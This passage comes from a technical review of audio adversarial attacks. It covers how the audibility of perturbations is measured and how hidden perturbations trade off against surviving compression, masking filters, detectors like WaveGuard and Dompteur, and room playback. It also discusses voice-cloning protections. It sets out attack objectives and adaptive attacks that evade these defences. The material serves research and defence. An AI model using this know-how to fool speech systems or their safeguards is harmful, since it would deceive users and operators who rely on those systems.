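| Signal-to-carrier ratio | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| NISQA | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Regression fitted to speech ratings | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

NISQA ranked the noisy clips well and the environmental ones fairly well, but its correlation across all the clips was only 0.14. A measure can correctly rank different amounts of one sound but fail to compare hiss with traffic. An optimiser that can choose between kinds of sound needs a measure that can compare them.

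The regression's 0.92 is probably too favourable, because the researchers fitted it by Duan and colleagues' procedure for music and describe no separate ratings for testing it. The low figure for signal-to-carrier ratio with noise is odd, given the steady rise in the ratings and the strong result for the length of δ. Large differences in level between the original recordings could explain it, but the researchers don't discuss this.

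Listeners used the scale to rate how similar the *speakers* sounded. Someone who heard loud traffic behind an unchanged voice could reasonably answer 7. The ratings therefore measure whether a perturbation preserved the voice, which matters in an attack on speaker recognition, but not whether the perturbation was audible.

Liu and colleagues' 2025 study of CDPAM on music was much larger. They took 10-second clips from 1,000 tracks and altered them in six ways: two kinds of broadband noise, noise confined to one Bark band, pitch changes, speed changes, and dynamic range compression. This produced 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips.

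The 200 volunteers did two tasks. In the first, at least five people rated each pair from 1 (identical) to 5 (dissimilar). In the second, a volunteer heard two altered versions of the same clip and chose the one closer to the original. Each version's score was the number of times volunteers chose it. The table gives rank correlations with these scores.

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| CDPAM | 0.22 |
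| SNR | 0.26 |
| PEMO-Q, a quality measure built on a model of hearing | 0.31 |
| Log-spectral distance, the difference between spectra on a logarithmic scale | 0.32 |
| Fréchet audio distance with MERT | 0.44 |
| PAMT, the proposed measure | 0.65 |

Fréchet audio distance compares the statistics of a neural network's internal values for two pieces of audio, and MERT is a network trained on music. Correlations with the ratings from the first task were lower, from 0.18 for SNR to 0.35 for Fréchet audio distance computed with MERT.

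PAMT trains a small network on top of a fixed MERT. Training pulls the original and altered versions of a clip together and pushes different clips apart. The small network also takes the kind and strength of the alteration as input, but the paper doesn't explain what that input should be for an adversarial perturbation, which has no such settings. Liu and colleagues propose using PAMT's distance as a budget when training music classifiers to resist attacks.

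Some of the disagreement in this study comes from the listeners' scores. The study collected 45,000 comparisons for 45,000 combinations of clips, so each combination apparently had one judgement, and each version's score rests on five. Even a perfect measure would not agree perfectly with scores that noisy. The scores also rank each version only against the five others made from the same clip. If the changes were obvious in all six, one version would still come first, so agreement with this ranking doesn't show that a measure can locate the limit of audibility.

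Correlations from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on how widely the clips vary in quality. PESQ agreed well with the listeners who rated Huang and Toda's attacks on UTMOS, but those clips varied widely. It might do much worse on clips that all sound nearly the same. In the University of the Basque Country's *how to fool audio models for ai*, Vadillo says that different types of audio will probably require different measures.

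### Conditions that change the answer

*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021), a study of attacks on voice biometrics, argues that online tests are a doubtful basis for claiming imperceptibility. Researchers cannot control participants' hearing or equipment, and the paper says such a claim requires a soundproof chamber and controlled headphones. It therefore tests only whether a clip is plausible, meaning that a trained person would accept it as an ordinary recording.

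After brief training, 119 online workers labelled clips as normal, abnormal or unsure. The attack had introduced more distortion than earlier ones because it also had to evade automatic checks, so the weaker claim was appropriate. The paper's figures for the gap between its adversarial clips and noisy but genuine recordings are inconsistent, so the study's design is more useful than its numbers.

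Whether listeners can hear the original makes a large difference. Schönherr and colleagues note that participants in their MUSHRA test could compare each clip with the original, which the target of an attack normally couldn't do. A test without the original is realistic for an attack on a stranger, but too lenient for a protected version of a recording that already circulates.

*From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (2026) attacks audio-language models with very low-frequency sound. In its listening test, 112 students rated how noticeable the noise was through consumer headphones or loudspeakers. The paper explains that ordinary loudspeakers reproduce such frequencies poorly, so low ratings could mean either that people can't hear the perturbation or that the equipment never produced it. Using two kinds of equipment doesn't separate these explanations if both reproduce low frequencies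 poorly.

Participants can also work out the answer from cues other than sound. Ettenhofer and colleagues embedded their clips in a web survey through SoundCloud, which displayed a small picture of each waveform. A participant might have seen extra noise in a pause.

Playback level affects both masking and the threshold in quiet, so participants who set their own volume are not all tested under the same conditions. In Vadillo and Santana's experiment, each person heard recordings of only one loudness. Anyone who was given quiet recordings and turned up the volume would have amplified the perturbation too. *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* kept the volume fixed within each session, which prevented participants from adjusting it between clips.

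Lin and colleagues made their test stricter by letting people replay each pair without a time limit, which gives listeners a better chance of finding a faint click than a single hearing would. Instructions also matter, because people who know that something is hidden listen differently from those who believe they are rating speech quality. Training should have a similar effect, and a study of inaudibility ought to include people who are practised at finding faults. Only 50 of Liu and colleagues' 200 volunteers had a musical background, and the paper gives no separate results for them.

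A perturbation is usually harder to hide in speech than in dense music because speech contains pauses, so a result for one kind of recording should not be assumed to hold for another. The attack in *Hearing Without Noticing?* includes selecting the pieces of music in which to embed commands.

### What a credible report of inaudibility should contain

The report should first state whether it claims that people cannot tell the clip from the original, would not be suspicious of it, or can still understand it. For the first claim, the main evidence should be an ABX test or a same-or-different test that includes identical pairs as controls. The researchers should test the finished files and draw them at random from the successful attacks, because a set picked by ear would only show that the best examples are good.

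The test also needs pairs with a faint difference that careful listeners are known to hear. If participants miss those too, their failure to hear the perturbation is weak evidence that it is inaudible. Papers should report the equipment, playback level, number of replays allowed, what participants were told, and how much experience they had. They should also report results separately for quiet and loud recordings, and for speech and music.

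The number of trials should depend on the size of the effect the researchers want to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that people hear the difference in fewer than 10% of trials, the upper limit on the ABX score must be below 55%. This takes about 270 independent trials if exactly half the answers are correct. A study needs about 620 trials to have an 80% chance of meeting this limit when nobody hears a difference. Few of the studies described here had nearly that many.

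Reporting that the score "did not differ significantly from chance" is not enough, because a smaller test makes that result more likely. The upper confidence limit shows how much audibility the test failed to rule out. Scores for each listener and each clip would reveal a single participant with sharp hearing or a single bad recording. If the clips were published with their SNR, masking excess and PESQ, other researchers could check which of those measures predicted the listeners' answers.

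## What a tight audibility limit costs when sound is compressed, filtered or played aloud

A listening test measures how a file sounds, but the model may receive an altered version. A codec may compress the file, a filter may clean it, or a loudspeaker may play it across a room to a microphone. Each of these changes the perturbation, and the best-hidden perturbations are often the easiest to destroy. A perturbation usually has to be stronger to survive, which makes it easier to hear.

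### Why hidden perturbations are fragile

A lossy codec such as MP3 stores masked sounds less accurately. A masking filter goes further and deletes everything below the masking threshold.

In the earlier masking example, an 80 dB masker at 1,000 Hz puts the threshold at 57.1 dB in the 1,200 Hz bin. If the speech has 50 dB in that bin and the perturbation has 55 dB, their combined level is typically about 56.2 dB. This is below the threshold, so the filter deletes the whole component, including the perturbation.

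At the masker's frequency the threshold is 71.6 dB, so a perturbation of 70 dB is also hidden. But the filter works on the sum of speech and perturbation, which lies between 76.7 and 82.4 dB depending on whether the two waves cancel or reinforce each other. This is above the threshold, so the filter lets the altered component through. A masking filter therefore removes hidden perturbations from the faint parts of the spectrum but leaves them in the loud parts, where an attacker who knows about the filter can put them.

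An encoder can damage the perturbation by rounding the values it stores. At 1,000 Hz, the rounding error can approach 71.6 dB before the model predicts that anyone will hear it, so the error could be as strong as the perturbation. The damage depends on the bit rate, because a higher rate allows finer rounding, and on whether the optimiser took the rounding into account.

### Filtering out what people cannot hear

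The 2021 defence *Dompteur* accepts that attackers will always find adversarial examples and tries to make those examples audible. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues added two filters to Kaldi, the open-source recogniser that Schönherr's group had attacked in 2018. One keeps only the frequencies from 200 to 7,000 Hz. The other is a masking filter, which keeps a bin of the short-time spectrum only if

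$$S(t,k) > H(t,k) + \Phi$$

where S is the level of the bin, H is its masking threshold and Φ is a margin in decibels. With a margin of 0 dB, the filter removes what the masking model predicts to be inaudible. A larger margin also removes faint sounds that people can hear.

They trained the recogniser from scratch on filtered speech, because ordinary recognisers use sounds that people cannot hear. Filtering the test recordings raised unmodified Kaldi's word error rate from 5.90% to 8.74%. The retrained version had a word error rate of 6.10% on filtered speech and 6.33% on unfiltered speech.

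The 2018 masking attack failed completely against the new system. Eisenhofer and colleagues then designed an *adaptive* attack, which used knowledge of the defence and calculated gradients through both filters. They tried it on 50 speech recordings with several step sizes and kept the least noisy successful example for each recording.

| System attacked | Successful attacks | Average segmental SNR |
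|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack without masking thresholds | 50 of 50 | 5.80 dB |
| Kaldi, attack with masking thresholds | 37 of 50 | 8.71 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.36 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.71 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.14 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.62 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

With a margin of 0 dB, every attack still succeeded, and the SNR was only 2.4 dB lower than for the attack on ordinary Kaldi without masking thresholds. This would be expected if the attack could still alter the loud components. Making the attack much noisier required a larger margin, which also raised the word error rate on ordinary speech, to 7.83% at 14 dB.

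The paper's headline figure is that the defence forces attackers to add 24.33 dB of perturbation. This is the difference between 8.71 dB and −15.62 dB, and it depends on just two successful attacks. With a 6 dB margin, 46 attacks succeeded and the difference is 13.4 dB, which is a more reliable estimate of the extra perturbation attackers need.

Without the masking filter, narrowing the frequency range from 300–7,000 Hz to 300–3,000 Hz made successful attacks only slightly louder, lowering their average segmental SNR from 7.82 to 7.27 dB. But it also reduced the number of successful attacks from 18 of 20 to 11 of 20.

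In the listening test, 355 people recruited online rated the sound quality of adversarial examples made against Kaldi and three versions of Dompteur. The ratings differed significantly across the six versions of each clip, but this was almost certain regardless of the defence because the six included the untouched original and a deliberately degraded anchor. The SNRs are better evidence that the strongest filters made the attacks audible, since noise with more energy than the speech is easy to hear.

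The adaptive attack apparently did not try to stay below the masking thresholds, and one that did might have been quieter. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AdvReverb* as part of a wider comparison. They attacked a keyword detector, a speaker identifier and a speech recogniser using a peak limit, an energy penalty and the masking penalty of Qin and colleagues. For each combination, they chose the least distorting setting at which more than 95% of attacks succeeded.

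Thirty volunteers then scored clips from 0 to 100 by how likely they thought each was to be a noisy adversarial example. Chen and colleagues summarised the scores by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where listeners mistake originals for adversarial examples as often as the reverse. Guessing gives a rate of 0.5.

| Limit on the perturbation | Listeners' equal error rate |
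|---|---|
| Peak limit | 0.07 |
| Energy penalty | 0.06 |
| Masking penalty | 0.28 |
| Masking penalty, optimised through Dompteur's filter | 0.07 |

The masking penalty made the attacks much harder for listeners to recognise, but Dompteur's filter sharply reduced their success, and none succeeded at a margin of 4 dB. When Chen and colleagues included the filter in the optimisation, 92% to 100% of attacks succeeded, but listeners could recognise them about as easily as attacks made with a simple peak limit.

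This is fairly direct evidence that an attack has to be more audible to survive the filter. The increase in audibility may be different for a properly retrained system, because Chen and colleagues appear to have placed the filter in front of existing models. With aggressive filtering, those models also performed very badly on ordinary recordings.

### Checking whether the transcript changes

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) uses the fragility of perturbations to detect attacks. It transcribes a recording before and after a transformation, and flags the recording as adversarial if the two transcripts differ by more than a set amount. A mild transformation should leave the words of ordinary speech intact but often removes an attack's target phrase from the transcript.

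They tested five transformations. Three were simple: reducing the sampling rate and restoring it, rounding each sample to 6 bits, and turning down the highest and lowest frequencies. The other two rebuilt the sound from a compact description of speech. One used a mel spectrogram, which omits the exact timing of the waves within each frame. The other used linear predictive coding (LPC), which describes the resonances of the vocal tract and recreates the sound by passing noise through them.

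Against attacks that took no account of it, the detector classified 95% to 100% of recordings correctly for targeted attacks and 83% to 92% for universal perturbations, depending on which of the five transformations it used. It detected Qin and colleagues' masked perturbations in nearly every case, and the transformations recovered the original words better from those recordings than from any other attack's. This fits the idea that well-hidden perturbations are fragile. However, the masked examples targeted a different recogniser from the Carlini–Wagner and universal ones, which may explain part of the difference.

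The adaptive attack required both transcripts to match the target t:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell(x+\delta,t) + \ell(g(x+\delta),t) \quad \text{subject to a peak limit}$$

Each success tightened the peak limit. The table gives the average perturbation that brought the detector's accuracy down to chance or below, on a scale where the largest possible sample value is about 32,768.

| Transformation | Largest sample of δ | Peak relative to the recording |
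|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | −45.3 dB |
| Turning down high and low frequencies | 92 | −44.1 dB |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 215 | −36.7 dB |
| Reducing the sampling rate | 342 | −32.7 dB |
| LPC | 2,167 | −16.7 dB |
| Mel spectrogram | 2,461 | −15.1 dB |

Evading the mel-spectrogram detector therefore took a perturbation about 30 dB stronger than the one needed to fool the recogniser alone. When Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues limited the perturbation to 500, that detector still classified 95.5% of recordings correctly. A perturbation survives this transformation only if it changes the broad pattern of energy in the speech, which people also hear.

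The 6-bit result shows that noise stronger than the perturbation does not necessarily protect a model. If 6 bits divide the full range into 64 equal steps, each step is 1,024 units wide, and the rounding error has an RMS of about 296. The successful perturbations peaked at 215 on average. They could work despite being smaller than the error because rounding is predictable. A small change can push a sample near a boundary into the next step, and an optimiser that accounts for the rounding can select which samples to push.

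Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues describe the perturbations that beat the simpler transformations as inaudible, but they ran no listening test. Vadillo and Santana's listeners easily heard perturbations averaging −40 to −48 dB in quiet recordings. The attacks in the table also used a peak limit, so their results do not show how audible a masking-based attack would have to become.

None of the five transformations is MP3 or a similar codec, although codecs do use rounding and LPC. The results support the general expectation that adversarial examples are less likely to survive codecs that keep only the broad shape of speech than codecs that only round its values. They do not measure the effect of any particular format or bit rate.

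### Playing the sound through a room

When a loudspeaker plays a recording, the microphone picks up the direct sound and delayed reflections from the walls and furniture. The room's impulse response h is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker produced a single sharp click. The room turns a recording x into the convolution h ∗ x, a sum of delayed and scaled copies of x. The equipment also adds noise and weakens some frequencies.

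An attacker who doesn't know the room needs one perturbation that works in many rooms. Because it must work in all of them, it has to be at least as large as the smallest perturbation that would work in each room alone.

For the two-sample toy clip, the smallest successful perturbation was (−0.12, −0.16), with length 0.2. If a second room leaves the starting score at 1 but changes the slopes from (3, 4) to (3, −4), the same perturbation raises the score to 1.28. The smallest perturbation that works in both rooms is (−0.33, 0), which is 4.4 dB stronger than the original.

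In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) made the first attacks of this kind on DeepSpeech. They minimised the average loss over simulated playback:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{h,w}\left[\,\ell\big(h * (x + B(\delta)) + w,\; t\big) + \lambda\|\delta\|\,\right]$$

Here h is drawn at random from 615 recorded impulse responses, w is random noise, and B is a filter that keeps only the perturbation's frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz. That range suits small loudspeakers, but it includes the frequencies where hearing is most sensitive.

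They tested two four-second music clips with three target phrases, playing each result ten times through a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone and ten times over FM radio. The SNR ranged from 0.2 to 13.4 dB when DeepSpeech had to produce the phrase every time, and from 4.2 to 14.6 dB when it had to do so in at least half of the plays. For a given clip and phrase, succeeding every time required an SNR 0.4 to 6.1 dB lower. Szurley and Kolter's attacks on DeepSpeech, which only had to work as files, had average SNRs of 24.1 and 27.9 dB, though on different recordings.

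Simulating rooms reduced the perturbation energy that attacks needed to survive playback. With the filter and random noise but no impulse responses, Yakura and Sakuma's attacks on one phrase worked only at SNRs of −4.2 and −3.8 dB. Adding the impulse responses raised these to 9.3 and 11.8 dB. They found no successful attack when they left out either the random noise or the filter. An attack optimised with a good model of the room can therefore use less energy than one optimised to withstand any disturbance, but it still needs more than one that is never played aloud.

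Between 32% and 56% of listeners noticed something abnormal in the clips, and one compared the sound to a bad phone connection. None of them made out the hidden phrase unaided. The paper describes no clean clips for comparison, so some listeners may have been reacting to the music itself.

Ettenhofer and colleagues' experiment measures this tradeoff more directly, because it used the same masking penalty with and without simulated echo. Listeners called 36% of clips clean when the attack did not have to withstand echo, and 6% when it did.

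### Perturbations that sound like an echo

An attacker can also give up on inaudibility and make the change sound natural. Chen and colleagues did this by disguising the perturbation as the echo of a room. They start with a real impulse response r, divide the recording into segments that roughly follow its speech sounds, and convolve each segment with its own slightly altered version r′ₖ. They join the results smoothly to make the adversarial recording x′, and minimise

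$$L(x') + \alpha\left(\|x * r - x'\|_2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|r - r'_k\|_2\right)$$

The first penalty keeps the result close to the original recording with ordinary echo, and the second keeps each altered impulse response close to the real one.

Convolution multiplies each frequency component of a sound by a factor. If that factor is 1.2, the component becomes 1.6 dB stronger and the perturbation is 14 dB below the original component. If the recording has no sound at some frequency, convolution adds none, apart from the echo of what came just before. The change therefore follows the speech and does not leave a steady hiss in long pauses. A masking filter also has difficulty removing it, because the altered components are audible.

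The attacks succeeded 95% to 99% of the time. The altered speech had SNRs below −4 dB and PESQ scores below 1.90 when compared with the dry originals, but SNRs of 18.7 to 30.3 dB and PESQ scores of 3.11 to 3.82 when compared with the originals plus ordinary echo. The second comparison is appropriate if a listener expects the speech to come from a room. It does not show that the file sounds like the original, since anyone who compared it with the dry recording would hear the echo.

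The listening results need the same care, because listeners judged the two methods against different references. They had an equal error rate of 0.37 in telling these attacks from ordinary echoing speech, and 0.28 in telling the masking attack from dry originals. When Chen and colleagues optimised the echo to survive Dompteur's filter with a 4 dB margin, the rate fell to 0.22. This was still well above the 0.07 for the masking attack under the filter, which suggests that the echo disguise survives filtering better than a hidden perturbation does.

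They also tried a detector that adds noise and further echo to a recording and checks whether the model's output changes. It ranked an adversarial clip as more suspicious than an ordinary one 91% to 95% of the time. After they included the detector in the optimisation, this fell to between 55% and 73% (guessing would give 50%), and 79% to 98% of attacks still succeeded.

Chen and colleagues conclude that their method overcomes the trade-off between effectiveness and stealth, but their evidence better supports the view that they changed the goal from an inaudible perturbation to an audible but unsuspicious one. The success rates also appear to be for files fed directly to the models. They used a loudspeaker in the listening test, but that test does not show whether the altered echo still works after a real room adds its own echo.

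### Protecting voices and songs

Voice protection makes it harder to keep a perturbation both inaudible and robust. Speakers know how their own recordings should sound and may refuse to publish a noisy version. The perturbation must also withstand whatever an impostor does to the published file, perhaps years later. The adaptive attacks on Dompteur and WaveGuard succeeded partly because the attackers knew the defence in advance. A protector lacks that advantage, because the impostor chooses the cleaning method after the protector has chosen the perturbation.

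Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSpeech*, designed a protection for the case where an impostor fine-tunes a cloning model on a victim's recordings. Their perturbation lowers the error of a stand-in cloning model on those recordings, so that later training finds little left to learn. A second term pushes the model's output towards random noise. The full objective is

$$L_{\text{mel}} + \beta L_{\text{noise}} + \alpha\left(L_{\text{STOI}} + \|\mathrm{STFT}(x+\delta)-\mathrm{STFT}(x)\|_2\right)$$

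where STFT is the short-time spectrum and α, the trade-off weight, is 0.05. A peak limit also applies.

Zhang and colleagues added the two perceptual terms because they considered a peak limit a poor guide to what people hear. But the spectral term is close to an ordinary energy penalty. The transform is linear, so the difference between the two spectra is the spectrum of δ, and with common settings its L2 norm is roughly proportional to ‖δ‖₂. The term therefore penalises hiss under a loud vowel as much as the same hiss in a pause. The STOI term does little to correct this, because it discards long pauses and ignores the highest frequencies.

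The peak limit is also loose. Its value, 8/255, is common in work on images, where pixels range from 0 to 255. On an audio scale from −1 to 1, it lets each sample change by up to 0.031. If a perturbation changed every sample by that much, speech with an RMS of 0.1 would have an SNR of only 10 dB. Read literally, the published algorithm does change every sample by the full limit, although the actual program probably takes smaller steps.

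The table gives results for one speaker. Similarity measures how close the cloned voice is to the real one, and Zhang and colleagues count a score above 0.25 as a successful clone. They made the perturbation using only BERT-VITS2, so the results for the other four models show whether it also protects against models it wasn't made with.

| Cloning model | Similarity without protection | With protection | Word error rate without protection | With protection |
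|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-VITS2 | 0.604 | 0.204 | 24.0% | 99.6% |
| StyleTTS 2 | 0.587 | −0.011 | 23.5% | 57.7% |
| MB-iSTFT-VITS | 0.668 | 0.172 | 21.3% | 94.7% |
| VITS | 0.652 | 0.178 | 20.2% | 93.3% |
| GlowTTS | 0.466 | 0.081 | 30.7% | 102.4% |

These effects are large compared with that of random noise, which lowered BERT-VITS2's similarity only to 0.472 when it replaced the optimised perturbation. But on a second collection with several speakers, similarity under protection was 0.273 for BERT-VITS2 and 0.267 for StyleTTS 2, both just above the cut-off, and StyleTTS 2's speech had a word error rate of only 17.0%.

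The paper labels these results with its name for the objective without the perceptual terms, so they probably show how well the protection works before any effectiveness is sacrificed to make it sound better. Zhang and colleagues also claim that the protection resists removal, data augmentation and retraining, but tests by a system's designers are weaker evidence than tests by someone trying to defeat it.

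Protections for singing have the same measurement problem. *My Music My Choice* (2025) reports a STOI of 0.944 for protected vocals and 0.558 for cloned output, which suggests that the protection damages the clone's intelligibility much more than the original's. A musician might still reject the protected version, because steady noise can be easy to hear even when STOI is above 0.99. The clone might also still sound like the singer, since STOI does not measure identity.

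Compression can also happen inside the cloning model. *RVCBench*, the 2026 benchmark of voice-cloning models, includes Fish-Speech and Spark-TTS, which represent speech as codec tokens, each chosen from a fixed list of sound patterns. A perturbation too small to change any token has no effect on anything the model computes from the tokens. A protector can optimise the perturbation to change the tokens of a known codec, but it may not change those of a codec that divides sounds differently.

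Researchers still disagree about how faint a protection should be. RVCBench describes the aim as an imperceptible perturbation. *SceneGuard*, however, deliberately adds audible noise, and *RoVo* accepts a large drop in predicted quality. An echo like Chen and colleagues' might be another compromise, but a speaker might not want it, and an impostor could try to remove it with software.

Cleaning also carries some risk for the impostor, because a protector could use Schwarzer and colleagues' attack on denoisers to make it fail. The protector would have to know which denoiser the impostor was going to use, though.

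Protecting recordings faster leaves less room to tune each one. *Silence-the-Mimic* (October 2026) distinguishes methods that optimise perturbations from methods that train a generator beforehand and then need no gradients to protect a new recording. A generator can work much faster, but without further optimisation it cannot lower the trade-off weight for a recording that is hard to protect or raise it for one where the perturbation is easy to hear.

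Adding a perturbation to a recording does not protect copies that are already public. *SongBsAb* (2024), which protects songs from singing-voice conversion, advises owners to replace old releases on every platform they control, but acknowledges that this does not affect copies impostors have kept. It also suggests giving each recipient of an unprotected song a copy with a different watermark, so that the owner can trace a leak.
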